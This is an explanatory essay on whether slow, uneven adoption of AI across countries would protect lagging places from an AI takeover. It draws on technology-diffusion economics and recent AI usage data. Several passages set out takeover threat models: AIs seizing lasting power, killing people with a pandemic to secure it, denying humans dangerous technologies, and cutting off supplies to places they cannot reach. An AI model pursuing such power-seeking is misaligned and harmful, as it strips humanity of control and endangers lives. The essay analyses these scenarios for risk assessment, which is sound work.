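# Uneven technology adoption between countries and the risk of AI takeover

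## Adoption lags, AI takeover and the argument that slow spread protects

New technologies have rarely reached every country at once. Railways, telephones and electricity each began in a few places and took decades to reach others, and even then some countries used them far more than others did. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026) puts the average delay between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country at 41 years. In many accounts of how artificial intelligence (AI) could go catastrophically wrong, AI systems, or the people who control them, gain power over almost the whole world within months or a few years. If AI spread the way telephones did, much of the world would not have it by then. That raises the question of whether the delay would protect the places that lag, or even stop the takeover.

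### Takeover and extinction

In an AI takeover, AI systems, or a small group of people using them, gain lasting control over humanity's future against the will of most people, whether or not anyone dies.

Writers define AI takeover differently. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024), the philosopher Adam Bales uses the term only for AI systems that actively seize power, and treats a human group that seizes power with AI as a separate danger. Ryan Greenblatt's definition in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* is narrower still. It covers only AIs that go egregiously against their developers' intentions and end up with effectively all power, and it excludes those that gained this power through trade with humans in which they mostly kept their side of the deals. Whether AIs or humans using AI take control makes little difference to whether a country's distance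 from the technology will protect it, so a wide definition that covers both suits this question better.

Greenblatt separately guesses that, if a takeover happens, about half of the people now living die in expectation and human extinction is about 25% likely. He calls the post "low-effort notes" on a very speculative topic, and the numbers are unreliable as measurements. They do show that someone can take takeover seriously and still expect some people to survive, though the survivors would have no say in what came next. Among the causes of death he lists, an AI might kill people to make its seizure of power safer, for instance with a pandemic, or its industry might expand until it boils the oceans. Either would also endanger people who never used AI.

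Bales distinguishes three things that survivors of a takeover might face. Domination is illegitimate power over people, which makes them do what they otherwise wouldn't. Incapacitation is the loss of the ability to build a decent life, which includes getting food and shelter, forming friendships and doing things that matter. Disenfranchisement is the loss of humanity's influence over where civilisation goes. If a takeover left a farming district alone, its people could still plant, marry and elect a council, so they would not be incapacitated, and if nobody gave them orders they would arguably not be dominated either. But they would be completely disenfranchised, because others would decide what happens to the climate, to the land next door and eventually to the district itself. Bales points out that this loss could make extinction more likely later, because many decisions now rest with people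 who care whether humanity continues.

The claim that slow spread protects people could mean that it keeps them alive or that it keeps them in control of something. Evidence for survival is not evidence for control, because a catastrophe could kill most of the world's people and leave a few islands of survivors who control nothing beyond their own shores.

### Adoption and reach

The modern way of measuring technological delay goes back to *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010). *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) builds on it to separate how late a technology arrives in a country from how much the country uses it, which people often confuse. When the number of telephone lines relative to the size of the economy is plotted over time for each country, the curves have roughly the same shape, but some are further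 to the right because telephones arrived later, and some are lower because they were used less.

The sideways shift is the adoption lag, the number of years between a technology's invention and its arrival in a given country. For telephones, this could be the wait between the first one anywhere and the first one in a particular capital city. The downward shift reflects a lower intensity of use, meaning how much a country uses the technology once it has it, relative to a benchmark group of rich countries. Two countries may both have electricity, but households in one run a lamp and a radio while those in the other run air conditioning all summer.

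In their model, Comin and Mestieri assume that better versions of each technology keep appearing, and they define the lag as the age of the best version a country uses. A lagging country therefore stays the same distance behind as the technology improves. This matters more for AI than it did for telephones. A country with a one-year lag in AI would be running last year's models and last year's defences.

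Neither quantity measures reach, the ability to affect people in a place whether or not that place has adopted the technology used to do it. Bombers can destroy a town in a country that has no aircraft, even if that country is a century behind in adopting aviation. The historical record of slow diffusion shows how long countries took to adopt technologies, not how long it took before others could use those technologies against them.

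Some attacks do depend on the target's level of technology. A hacker who wants to black out a city needs it to have a computerised grid, and a chatbot that manipulates voters needs them to have phones. A pathogen can infect people whatever technology they use. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, stress that a biological attacker has to procure materials, get access to specialised equipment and learn the hands-on skills that written instructions leave out. But those delays arise on the attacker's side, so the victim's level of technology doesn't lengthen them.

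### Two opening positions

The argument that a fast global takeover is implausible starts from history. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor give a leading statement of the underlying view in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They describe a long chain of steps between a gain in AI capability and any effect on society. Developers have to turn a model into a product, then users have to learn what to do with it, and then organisations and laws have to change around it. Each step can go only so fast, and institutional change is the least predictable. Their example is air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks. On this view, benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, so there are many points at which to intervene, and a more capable model does not remove them. Narayanan and Kapoor think this would hold even if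 AI began to improve itself, because the limits are outside the AI.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026), a survey of the policy debate, describes the historical model behind this camp's view. Electricity mattered enormously, but it raised productivity only after factories had reorganised around it. The same reasoning seems reassuring when applied to takeover, because an AI that has not been adopted by a country's banks, ministries and army cannot use them against the country from inside.

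Narayanan and Kapoor, two of the most prominent advocates of the view that AI will spread slowly, write that their economic and safety arguments are largely separate. Slow diffusion supports the economic one. Their safety argument is that people can keep AI under control without first solving alignment, the problem of making an AI's goals match what people want. In their Knight Institute essay, they say that misuse risk depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a capability, since an attacker can skip the slow process of organisational adoption. They therefore do not rely on slow diffusion to protect against attack. They also grant that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI comes to improve itself recursively.

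The opposing position starts from the fact that AI is software, which can travel over existing phone networks and cables, whereas a railway company had to lay track into every town it served. The old delay between countries has nearly gone for the technologies that carry AI. Comin (2016) found that mobile phones and the internet reached developed and developing countries within very few years of each other. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, judge that people have taken up AI faster than they took up the personal computer, though very unevenly between regions. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves accept that companies can now offer a new capability to hundreds of millions of users almost instantly.

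People in what the Federation of American Scientists calls the "autonomous power" camp think that steep effects from AI are plausible within years, and that AI may also become an actor in its own right, with aims that no longer come from any human's intent. They tend to compare AI with biological evolution or pandemics rather than with electricity. This comparison matters to the argument that slow adoption protects countries, because a pandemic can reach a country without anyone there choosing to adopt it.

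The argument that slow spread offers little protection also has a gap. An internet connection can bring a chatbot to a village without putting a power station under the chatbot's control. The Federation of American Scientists also raises the possibility that some capabilities take off steeply while adoption elsewhere stays slow. Whether slow spread protects would be hardest to answer in that case, because each side would be partly right.

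### Access, use and hosting

Some of the quarrel comes from treating three different gaps between countries as one.

The gap in access to capable models is fairly narrow for anyone with an internet connection. Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the frontier, because companies sell access over the internet and open-weight models, whose trained parameters are public, follow close behind.

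The gap in use is much wider. Narayanan and Kapoor write in their newsletter that "deployment is not diffusion"; what counts is how many people use a capability, for how long and for what. They cite a survey in which a majority of American doctors said they used AI, but note that this included transcribing dictated notes. A doctor who uses AI only for that counts as an adopter but has handed over almost nothing to it. The differences between countries are just as large. Bengio and colleagues report that most people in some countries now use AI, while probably only a small minority do across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

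Countries also differ in hosting, which covers who builds the models and where the chips and data centres are. A country can close its access gap in an afternoon but may never come close to closing its hosting gap. If its people use a model hosted abroad, only someone abroad can shut it down. Open-weight models change that only for those with enough hardware to run them.

A country can have one of these gaps without the others. A government that runs its tax system on a model in a foreign data centre has full access and heavy use but hosts nothing. Another country might host vast data centres for customers overseas while its own citizens hardly use AI. The level of use determines how much an AI could seize from inside a country, and hosting determines who could cut the country off. Access affects who could become an attacker, including a small group in a country that otherwise barely uses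 the technology. Adoption lags and intensity of use correspond loosely to access and use, but neither measures where the machines are or who controls them. A country could therefore score well on both and still depend completely on someone else.

### The four premises

Stated in full, the argument that slow spread protects has four premises:

1. The takeover needs the lagging place.
2. The route to that place runs through technology it has not adopted.
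3. The lag is longer than the attacker needs, or is willing to wait.
4. The place can live without the places already taken.

The argument needs all four, and later sections test them.

Whether an AI takeover requires control of lagging countries depends on the AI's goals. Bales argues that an AI with narrow goals would have little reason to control all of civilisation, while one with long-term, large-scale goals might want every resource and treat even slight human interference as a threat. But he also observes that the AI might be able to remove humans as a threat just by denying them a few dangerous technologies. It would not need to take these from a country that never had them. If controlling a handful of countries is enough to settle humanity's future, the AI may leave the lagging countries alone and still complete its takeover.

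How much slow adoption protects a country depends on how a takeover would happen. Some scenarios work through widespread use of AI in the economy and the state, and a country that hardly uses AI would block that route. Others begin in a few data centres and rely on what the attacker can do from outside the country, so the country's own use of AI matters much less.

The historical figures measure something slightly different from what the argument about waiting needs. Fink and colleagues trace slow diffusion to missing skills, missing infrastructure and poor access to finance, among other things, and Comin and Mestieri mention interest groups that use the political system to hold a technology back. These are obstacles for people who want to adopt a technology, or for their governments. An attacker that brings its own equipment doesn't need a loan or political approval. It might also be patient.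 Greenblatt estimates that delaying an AI's industrial expansion by less than a year would lose it well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. If the loss grows in proportion to the delay, forty years would still lose it less than a millionth. The better reason to hurry is that waiting gives everyone else time to organise or to build a rival AI, so an attacker can wait safely only if nobody is left who could threaten it.

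The last premise is that places with low AI adoption are self-sufficient, which isn't guaranteed. A country with very few computers may import most of its medicine. Even a place that no attacker can reach directly may need fuel, fertiliser, spare parts or foreign payments from places that have already been taken over, and closing a port would then be as effective as an invasion.

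## How long technologies have taken to spread between countries

Economists infer a figure like 41 years from the shape of a curve, not from records of when each country installed its first telephone, so the figure can be no more accurate than the curve.

### The curve behind the figures

The oldest curve in the field describes maize. In 1957 the economist Zvi Griliches traced how much of the corn acreage in several US states farmers had planted with hybrid seed. The share crept up for some years, climbed steeply and then levelled off, in the shape of a stretched S. Economists usually write this as a logistic function:

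share of adopters = c / (1 + e^−(a + s·t))

Here t is time, c is the ceiling that the share approaches, s sets how fast the share rises, and a shifts the whole curve earlier or later. The share rises fastest when it is at half its ceiling. Fink and colleagues say the start is slow because people are cautious and wait to see how a new thing works out for others before they pay for it.

An S-curve shows how many firms or households have adopted a technology, but not how much each of them uses it. This matters little for hybrid seed, which a field either has or doesn't, but a lot for machinery in a cotton mill. *An Intensive Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Mestieri, 2010) cites a classic study of spinning machines around 1900, which found that the number of spindles each worker operated differed greatly between countries and that this explained much of the difference in productivity.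 Drawing an S-curve for a country also requires data on which firms or households have adopted the technology, and for most countries and most of history nobody collected it.

Comin, Hobijn and Rovito (2006), in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, avoided both problems by counting machines and output, such as telephones in a country or tons of steel from a certain kind of furnace, instead of adopters. Their data, now known as CHAT (Cross-country Historical Adoption of Technology), cover about 115 technologies in more than 150 countries over 200 years. Measured this way, technologies no longer follow the logistic curve, partly because people can still make more calls once every household has a telephone and the share of adopters cannot rise. The data also show that levels of adoption differ between countries about five times as much as income per person does, and that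 a country near the bottom for one technology tends to be near the bottom for the others.

Comin and Hobijn proposed a different curve, and Comin and Mestieri extended it. Without its adjustments for national income, it is:

log use = b1 + b2·t + b3·ln(t − invention year − lag)

The term b2·t is a steady upward trend. The last term starts when the technology arrives, rises very fast and then flattens. Ten years after arrival, it grows a tenth as fast as it did after one year. A longer lag delays this rise and so moves the curve to the right. The constant b1 moves the curve up or down, and the estimate of intensity comes from b1 after a correction for late arrival. Because the scale is logarithmic, a country whose b1 is lower by 0.69 has half as much of the technology at every date.

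The effect of a later arrival fades with time, but the effect of a lower b1 does not. A century after telephones arrived, the last term is nearly flat in every country, so it makes little difference whether they came in 1890 or 1910.

To estimate the lag, Comin and Hobijn assume that b2 and b3 are the same in every country and take their values from the United States, which has the best data. Comin and Mestieri also use Britain and France. They can then estimate a country's lag from how sharply its curve bends. If use is rising steeply but slowing down fast, the technology must have arrived recently, and if the line is almost straight, it must have arrived long ago. Comin and Mestieri tested the assumption by letting each country have its own b3, and could not reject a common value for 94% of the country-technology pairs.

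Comin and Hobijn estimate that merchant ships with engines arrived in the United States in 1813, in Argentina in 1868, in Japan in 1901 and in Nigeria in 1959. British steamers had been calling on the Nigerian coast since the 1850s, so 1959 can only be the date for Nigeria's own fleet. The method estimates when a country started building up its own stock of a technology, although Fink and colleagues describe the lag as the time until a country's first recorded adoption. Foreign steamships, and whatever they carried, could reach Nigeria for about a century before the estimated date.

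A cruder measure compares levels of use without using the curve. Vietnam reached the United States' 1980 level of personal computers in 1994, so by this measure it was 14 years behind. This is easy to understand, but it doesn't separate getting a technology late from using less of it. A country that got computers at the same time as the United States but bought half as many would also look years behind.

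### Faster arrival, shallower use

Comin and Mestieri applied the curve to 25 technologies in 139 countries. The average lag is 42 years, and the average intensity of use is 47% of the Western level, where "Western" means 17 rich countries, including Japan. Some of their estimates:

| Technology | Invented | Average lag (years) | Average intensity, Western countries = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spinning spindles | 1779 | 130 | 83% |
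| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 110 | 75% |
| Telephone | 1876 | 49 | 34% |
| Electricity | 1882 | 47 | 48% |
| Cars | 1885 | 36 | 27% |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 55% |
| Mobile phones | 1973 | 14 | 48% |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 47% |

The 47% average understates the gap because it includes the Western countries themselves, which are at 100% by definition and account for about a quarter of the estimates. Without them, the average falls to roughly 36%.

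The time new technologies take to arrive has converged between Western countries and the rest of the world. On the trend lines that Comin and Mestieri fitted, a technology invented in 1820 took 37 years to arrive in a Western country and 79 years elsewhere. One invented in 1983 took 11 and 14 years, so the gap shrank from more than forty years to less than four. Comin and Hobijn found that lags had been getting shorter throughout the two centuries in their data, so the trend began before digital technology. They also found that individual countries could cut their lags quickly, as Japan did from the second half of the nineteenth century and the East Asian "tigers" did in the second half of the twentieth. Both cases coincided with an economic boom.

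Unlike the gap in adoption lags, the gap in intensity of use was wider for newer technologies. On the fitted line, non-Western use is 55% of the Western level for a technology invented in 1820 and 24% for one invented in 1983. This trend is much looser than the one for lags, as the year of invention explains only 11% of the variation in intensity among non-Western countries. In the table, for example, cars, invented in 1885, have a wider gap than the internet. Using newer data, Fink and colleagues also find that relative use fell for technologies invented before 1990, but by 0.29% for each later year of invention, compared with Comin and Mestieri's 0.50%. The widening is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

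Comin, Hobijn and Rovito also found that countries catch up within a typical technology, closing the gap by about 4% a year, a rate that halves it in 17 years. But a country can be catching up on electricity while it falls behind on computers. If each new technology opens another wide gap, a poor country may spend a century catching up without getting close to the overall technological frontier.

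### How shallow use widened the income gap

Income per person in the Western countries was 1.9 times the level elsewhere in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000. To see how much of that widening their two trends could produce, Comin and Mestieri put them into a model of economic growth in which a country's output depends on how soon and how much it uses each technology. In the model, improvements in the best available technology raise incomes by 0.2% a year until 1765, when James Watt developed his steam engine, and by 2% a year after that.

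A delay in adopting technology has little effect on income when technology hardly improves. A country 42 years behind a frontier that grows by 0.2% a year is about 8% poorer than the leaders. If the frontier grows by 2% a year, the same delay leaves the country with less than half their income. The Industrial Revolution could therefore have created a large income gap even if delays had not become longer. In a simulation where adoption delays and intensity both stay at their pre-industrial levels, the income gap still doubles by 2000.

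In Comin and Mestieri's full model, late arrival of technologies and low intensity of use each account for about half of the income divergence during the nineteenth century. In the twentieth, shorter lags should have helped poorer countries catch up, but the falling intensity of use outweighed this effect. By 2000, the income gap had grown by a factor of 2.95 in the simulation and 3.9 in reality, so technology accounts for about 75% of the increase. When Comin and Mestieri held intensity at its pre-industrial level and let only the lags change, relative incomes in 2000 were almost the same as in 1820.

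The 75% estimate depends on the model. It falls to 67%, still most of the divergence, if demand for technology can rise faster than income. A larger problem is that nobody knows why use of technology diverged. Comin and Mestieri checked whether newer technologies need more capital and found no such pattern. Institutions in poorer countries don't easily explain the divergence either, because on the whole they have become more like those of rich countries. Until the cause is known, it is hard to say whether to expect the same divergence with the next technology.

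### The mobile exception

Fink and colleagues have evidence that this pattern may no longer hold. Their paper for the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency, extends the earlier work to 31 technologies by adding electric cars, solar and wind power and three generations of mobile network. The average lag hardly changes, at 41 years, but 4G took only 2 years on average to arrive, and the gap in use disappears for the mobile generations. They estimate that intensity of use in developing economies is 110% of the level in advanced economies for 2G, 98% for 3G and 135% for 4G, compared with an average of 28% for the fixed telephone. They attribute this to leapfrogging, in which countries that never finished their landline networks went straight to mobile and used it more heavily than countries with landlines.

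This is weak evidence that poor countries will soon use digital technology, presumably including AI, as deeply as rich ones. The mobile series measure how many people live within range of a network, whether or not they own a phone. Such counts have a ceiling of 100%, and Comin and his colleagues designed their method to avoid them. Coverage in rich countries is close to that ceiling, so 135% cannot mean that a third more people in poorer countries have a signal. It must come largely from the way the model adjusts for income and timing. The developing economies' lead does not appear in the same paper's older series for mobile phones and the internet, which are closer to measuring use. In those series, average intensity is 43% and 44% of the advanced level.

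Countries sometimes leapfrog, skipping an older technology and going straight to a newer one. WIPO's *World Intellectual Property Report 2026* (2026) gives two examples, off-grid power in Africa and M-Pesa, the Kenyan service that lets people send money by phone. But it also reports that in 2023 only 12% of Africans had access to 5G, compared with 74% of Europeans. Richer countries are well into the next generation of network by the time poorer ones catch up on the previous one.

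Fink and colleagues also drop many of their estimates because they are imprecise or imply that a country adopted a technology more than ten years before it was invented. This leaves 57% of the 2,233 country-technology pairs, including 32 of 54 countries for 4G and 23 of 110 for 2G. Comin and Hobijn lost about a third of their estimates in the same way. They explain that some data are too noisy to show a bend in the curve, some series begin long after the technology arrived, and in some African countries decolonisation or civil war bent the curve the wrong way. The missing countries are therefore not a random sample, and some of them probably have among the longest lags. The ten-year allowance is also very loose for a technology with an average lag of two years, and about a tenth of the remaining countries appear to have adopted 4G before its launch.

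According to the paper's abstract, lags fell from 50 years for technologies invented before 1950 to 15 years for those invented after 2000. But the paper covers only two technologies invented after 2000, 3G with an average lag of 7 years and 4G with an average of 2. The 15-year figure seems to describe all the paper's technologies invented since 1950, which have an average lag of about 17 years.

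Some of the contrast between slow hardware and fast networks also comes from the choice of starting dates. Fink and colleagues date the invention of electric cars to 1973, when General Motors built a prototype of a small city car, and find an average lag of 37 years. Nearly all the estimates lie between 33 and 40 years, so electric cars reached the 21 countries at roughly the same time. Most of the lag was time that all the countries spent waiting for the cars and charging points to become good enough. Solar power's 56-year lag is measured from a laboratory cell in 1954, while the lag for 4G is measured from its commercial launch in Norway in 2009, when the engineering was already finished.

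AI is an extreme example of how the measured lag depends on the starting date. It took most of a lifetime to get from the early research to ordinary users anywhere. But WIPO reports that it had users in virtually every country within days of ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

### Extending the trend to 2022

Fink and colleagues leave generative AI out of their estimates because it is too new. Their trend lines still make it possible to work out what lag history would predict for a technology invented in 2022. The lines give the logarithm of the lag as a constant minus a fixed amount for each year after 1820, and 2022 is 202 years after 1820:

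- Developing economies: exp(4.538 − 0.0122 × 202) ≈ 8 years
- Advanced economies: exp(3.673 − 0.00678 × 202) ≈ 10 years

The trend lines imply that a new technology would reach poorer countries in eight years and rich ones in ten. The line for developing economies starts higher and falls faster, so the two lines cross at technologies invented around 1980, and poorer countries would be first to get every technology invented after that. Nothing in the data suggests that this happened, and the same study finds that advanced economies are consistently the early adopters. The crossing comes from fitting straight lines to two centuries of technologies, most of them invented before 1950.

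Other fits give other answers for 2022:

| Trend line | Lag in rich countries | Lag in other countries |
|---|---|---|
| Comin and Mestieri, 25 technologies | 8 years | 9 years |
| Fink and colleagues, all 31 technologies | 10 years | 8 years |
| Fink and colleagues, only technologies invented after 1990 | 1 year | 2 years |

Comin and Mestieri's lines keep rich countries ahead for now, but they also cross later this century. The last row gives the most plausible order, but it is based only on the three mobile generations, with just 12 estimates for advanced economies. Depending on the line used, AI is predicted to take between one and ten years to arrive, and the lines don't reliably predict which countries will get it first.

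The kind of technology is a better guide to the adoption lag than the average. Fink and colleagues found that differences between technologies explained 58% of the variation in lags on their own, and differences between countries 28%. Technologies that run on equipment people already have, as 4G handsets and chatbots largely do, arrive within a few years or less. Those that need new physical networks or local adaptation still take decades. WIPO notes that genetically modified crops need about 16.5 years from discovery to regulatory approval, and that solar panels took more than half a century to reach a noticeable share of the market.

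Chatbots need only a phone and a signal, so they can spread much as 4G did. Electricity is a closer precedent for an AI that runs a port or a tax office, because such a system needs reliable power, digital records and staff who have reorganized their work around it.

The long average lag therefore gives very little support to the argument that slow spread protects countries. The average comes mostly from technologies invented before 1950, such as ships, tractors and electricity, and it gives no reason to expect a forty-year delay for a technology that travels over a phone network. There is more reason in the record to expect that firms and offices in poorer countries will use AI much less than those in rich countries, possibly for decades after AI arrives.

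## How unevenly AI is spreading

Trend lines fitted to earlier technologies predict that AI will take one to ten years to reach poorer countries. AI companies now publish enough data about their users to replace that estimate with a rough measurement.

### Access

ChatGPT had a million users five days after its launch in November 2022 and 400 million by February 2025 (Misra, Wang et al., 2025, *Measuring AI Diffusion*). According to Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report*, more than 1.2 billion people used AI tools in under three years, a faster uptake than that of the internet, the personal computer or the smartphone. Much of this speed was possible because of those earlier technologies, since people could open ChatGPT on a device they already owned.

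Falling costs also shorten the wait for users with little money. The research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given score on a benchmark, a standard test of what a model can do, has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a job that costs a dollar today would cost about eight cents in a year and less than one cent in two. A clinic that can't afford a capability now may well be able to afford it before long. But the estimate is for a fixed level of ability. The newest models can stay expensive, so poorer users get what richer users had some time ago.

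Open-weight models limit that delay. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka puts the best of them some months behind the frontier. A hosting company in any country can run such a model and sell access to it cheaply, which can change who gets served. For example, The Decoder reports from Microsoft's data that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, has 89% of the market in China and that people in Africa use it two to four times as much as people elsewhere.

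For someone with a phone, a signal and a language the models handle well, the lag in access is months, or perhaps a year or two if they use only what is free. This does not apply to models that companies do not release.

### Users by country

Microsoft has the broadest count of users. For 147 economies, it estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product in a given period. Its latest figures, released in September 2026, cover the second quarter of that year. The Thai news site RYT9 reports that the world share was 18.8%, up from 17.8% in the first quarter. The United Arab Emirates had the highest share at 73.3%, followed by Singapore at 64.3% and Ireland at 49.9%.

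In the full table of Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026), Cambodia comes last with 5.7%, just below Afghanistan, Tajikistan and Turkmenistan. The United States, where many of the leading models come from, is only 21st with 31.3%.

On the whole, use follows income. Misra and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.83 between a country's AI use and its output per person, where 1 would mean that the two rankings were identical. Microsoft also groups countries into a "Global North" of rich industrial countries and a "Global South" of mostly poorer ones:

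| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap (percentage points) | South as a share of North |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 57% |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 57% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 56% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 56% |

Microsoft describes this as a widening divide, and the gap in percentage points has grown. But the last column shows that use in the South has stayed at a little over half of use in the North, because both have grown at almost the same relative rate. A gap in percentage points also tends to widen early on even when the group behind will eventually catch up, since the leaders reach the steep part of the S-curve first. Four readings over about a year are too few to show whether the South will catch up.

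### How Microsoft counts users

Microsoft can't observe most AI use directly. It sees what happens on Windows computers whose owners have agreed to send it diagnostic data, and it estimates the rest. Misra and colleagues give the basic formula:

AI user share = (share of Microsoft users who use AI) × (share of people with a computer) × (mobile scaling factor)

For the first term, the researchers look for visits to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, DeepSeek and similar services, leaving out people who use the computer for less than 90 minutes a month. Where unusually few people share their data, including in parts of Europe, they blend the local figure with the global average, which probably makes those countries look more alike than they are.

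For the second term, the researchers estimate the number of computers and tablets per working-age person, then rescale it so that the country with the fewest gets 0.1 and a country at the 90th percentile gets 1. The floor of 0.1, which the researchers chose rather than measured, keeps estimates for very poor countries from falling to almost zero.

The mobile factor is the ratio of mobile to desktop web traffic in each country. Suppose 30% of Microsoft users in a very poor country use AI, the country is at the floor of 0.1, and it has twice as much mobile traffic as desktop traffic. The desktop share is then 3% and the mobile share 6%. The researchers add the two shares and subtract their product to avoid counting people twice, which gives 8.8%. That is close to the figures Microsoft publishes for many African countries, and in this example two-thirds of it comes from phone use that Microsoft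 did not observe.

The estimate could be too low or too high. If a country's mobile ratio is more than 1.8 times the regional average, the researchers use the average instead, which lowers the estimate in the places where almost everybody goes online by phone. But web traffic on phones may be mostly video and messaging, in which case it would overstate how much people use AI on them.

Microsoft had too little data on many African countries, so its table gives each of them the average for its region. Nigeria, Niger and ten of their neighbours all have 10.1% in the first quarter of 2026, although Nigeria's output per person is about two and a half times Niger's.

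China is a bigger problem for the global figures. Misra and colleagues warn that their data are limited in Russia, in Iran and partly in China. They estimate that use in China rose to 20% after DeepSeek's success in early 2025, but Microsoft later put it at 16.4% for a year after that. Microsoft must count China in the South, because its averages for North and South fit its world average only if the North has about a fifth of the people. China makes up roughly a quarter of the South's working-age population, so if true Chinese use were ten percentage points higher, the South's average would rise by more than two points.

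The broad ranking is more reliable than any single number in it. A correction to the data is very unlikely to put Cambodia above Norway, for example. But a difference of one or two points means little, as does one quarter's change in a country where Microsoft has data from few computers.

### Light and heavy use

Microsoft's measure counts someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe and someone who has it write software all day as one user each. Anthropic's index for its own model, Claude, is closer to a measure of volume. It divides a country's share of all Claude use by its share of the working-age population, so a country whose two shares are equal scores 1. In 2025 Singapore scored 4.6 and Nigeria 0.2, a 23-fold difference per working-age person. Microsoft's figures for the two countries at about that time, 58.6% and 8.7%, differ by less than sevenfold.

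Claude is only one product, and many of its users are programmers, so the index exaggerates the gap in overall AI use. Still, the gap between countries seems to be wider for more demanding uses. In January 2026, OpenAI reported threefold differences in the use of advanced capabilities even among countries where ChatGPT is popular.

In *The Jagged Global Economy*, Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) use data from all three companies to ask whether a country's mix of jobs can predict each company's figures, rather than to check the companies against one another. For every occupation, they take an estimate of how much of the work AI could speed up, then average these estimates across a country's workers. The averages range from 0.14 in Burundi, where most people farm, to 0.37 in Luxembourg, which has an unusually large finance industry.

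This score predicts all three sets of figures, but the slopes are very different. An increase of 0.10 goes with a share of users 19 percentage points higher on Microsoft's measure and with 12 times as much Claude use per person. The fitted line for Claude implies a difference of about 300-fold between Burundi and Luxembourg, the countries at its two ends. A line fitted to many countries is a poor guide to the two at its ends, but a gap this large suggests that a simple count of users can miss much of the inequality.

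Differences in jobs are a plausible reason for AI's uneven spread. Office and knowledge work makes up 61% of employment in the United States, 14% in India and 5% in Mozambique, where nearly three-quarters of workers are in agriculture. An accountant could use a chatbot every hour, while a farmer might occasionally ask one about a crop disease. But the study can't separate the effect of jobs from that of poverty, because richer countries also have more office jobs. Income alone explains 77% of the variation in the exposure score.

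In Anthropic's 2025 data, people in low-use countries are more likely than people in high-use countries to hand Claude a whole task instead of going back and forth with it, even after Anthropic accounts for the mix of tasks. This could matter for oversight, because someone who drafts a contract with an AI clause by clause has a chance to notice where it goes wrong. Someone who asks for the finished contract sees only the result, and may not have the time or training to check it. If offices also delegate whole tasks, a country could supervise AI badly even if it uses relatively little of it.

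That is speculative, because the first users in a low-use country may be specialists who know what they can safely delegate, and the habit may fade as more people start using AI. The habit also doesn't mean that these countries have delegated more in total. Even if every Nigerian conversation with Claude were full delegation and only half of Singapore's were, Singapore would delegate more than eleven times as much per person.

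### What keeps people from using AI

Using a chatbot takes electricity, an internet connection and some basic skill with a device. Misra and colleagues call this a funnel, since people drop out at each stage. Microsoft's report for the first quarter of 2026 gives the share of people who get through each one, and from those shares it is possible to work out where the North pulls ahead:

| Stage | Global North | Global South | North's lead at this stage |
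|---|---|---|---|
| Has electricity | 98% | 89% | 1.10 times |
| Is online, among those with electricity | 92% | 74% | 1.24 times |
| Has basic digital skills, among those online | 78% | 73% | 1.06 times |
| Uses AI, among those with the skills | 39% | 32% | 1.23 times |

Multiplying the four leads gives the North's total lead of 1.79 times as many users. This assumes that everyone at one stage has passed through the earlier ones, which is only roughly true.

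Electricity is the oldest of these technologies and the one the fewest people lack, though about one person in nine in the Global South still has none. That figure doesn't include people whose supply fails for hours a day. A charged phone keeps working through those outages, but an office that has moved its records to an AI system can't.

Differences in internet access account for the largest part of the gap. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for communications, estimated that 2.2 billion people were offline in 2025. Misra and colleagues report that only 27% of people in low-income countries have reliable internet access. They argue that lack of access, rather than lack of interest, is the main thing holding AI back there. In the 15 countries with the lowest internet use for which they had enough data, an average of 9% of working-age people used AI.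 Among those who were online, the average was 23%, slightly higher than the 20% in other countries. In Zambia, 34% of working-age people who were online used AI.

There are reasons to discount this. People who are online in Zambia are presumably richer and better educated than those who aren't, and Misra and colleagues expect the next people to connect may take up AI more slowly. Their method also raises the estimate for countries with very few computers, and dividing a raised estimate by a small online population produces a large share. For Burundi, which has only a regional estimate, the same division gives 55% of internet users using AI, a higher share than in Norway. Microsoft's own funnel supports a more modest conclusion. If the South had the North's electricity and internet connections, and nothing else changed, its AI use would rise from 15.4% to about 21%, closing roughly half of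 the gap.

Language probably explains some of the other half. About 61% of Cambodia's people were online, but fewer than 8% of those used AI, and the country is last in Microsoft's table. Laos and Armenia are similar. All three countries have national languages with their own scripts and relatively few speakers, and none of these languages is among the 14 in the multilingual test that Microsoft uses to track progress. In Zambia, by contrast, English is the official language. Language can't be the whole explanation, because Cuba also has very low use among people online even though Spanish speakers are well served.

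Japan offers some evidence that better language support brings in users. On a common test of knowledge, GPT-3.5 scored 70% in English and 50% in Japanese. GPT-4o narrowed that gap to 9 points, and GPT-5 did slightly better in Japanese than in English on a harder version. The share of Japanese people using AI rose from 16.7% in the first half of 2025 to 22.5% in early 2026, much faster than the world average. Microsoft also links a jump in AI use in South Korea to a model that handled Korean better. But the newer models improved at everything else too, and Japan introduced national AI policies at about the same time. Companies also have a strong commercial reason to get Japanese right, and a weaker one for Lao, which has a few million speakers, most of them poor.

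The basic digital skills that the ITU records make less difference than one might expect, because internet users in the South are nearly as likely to have them as those in the North. These skills include finding and handling information online, but there are no comparable figures on whether people can tell when an AI's fluent answer is wrong.

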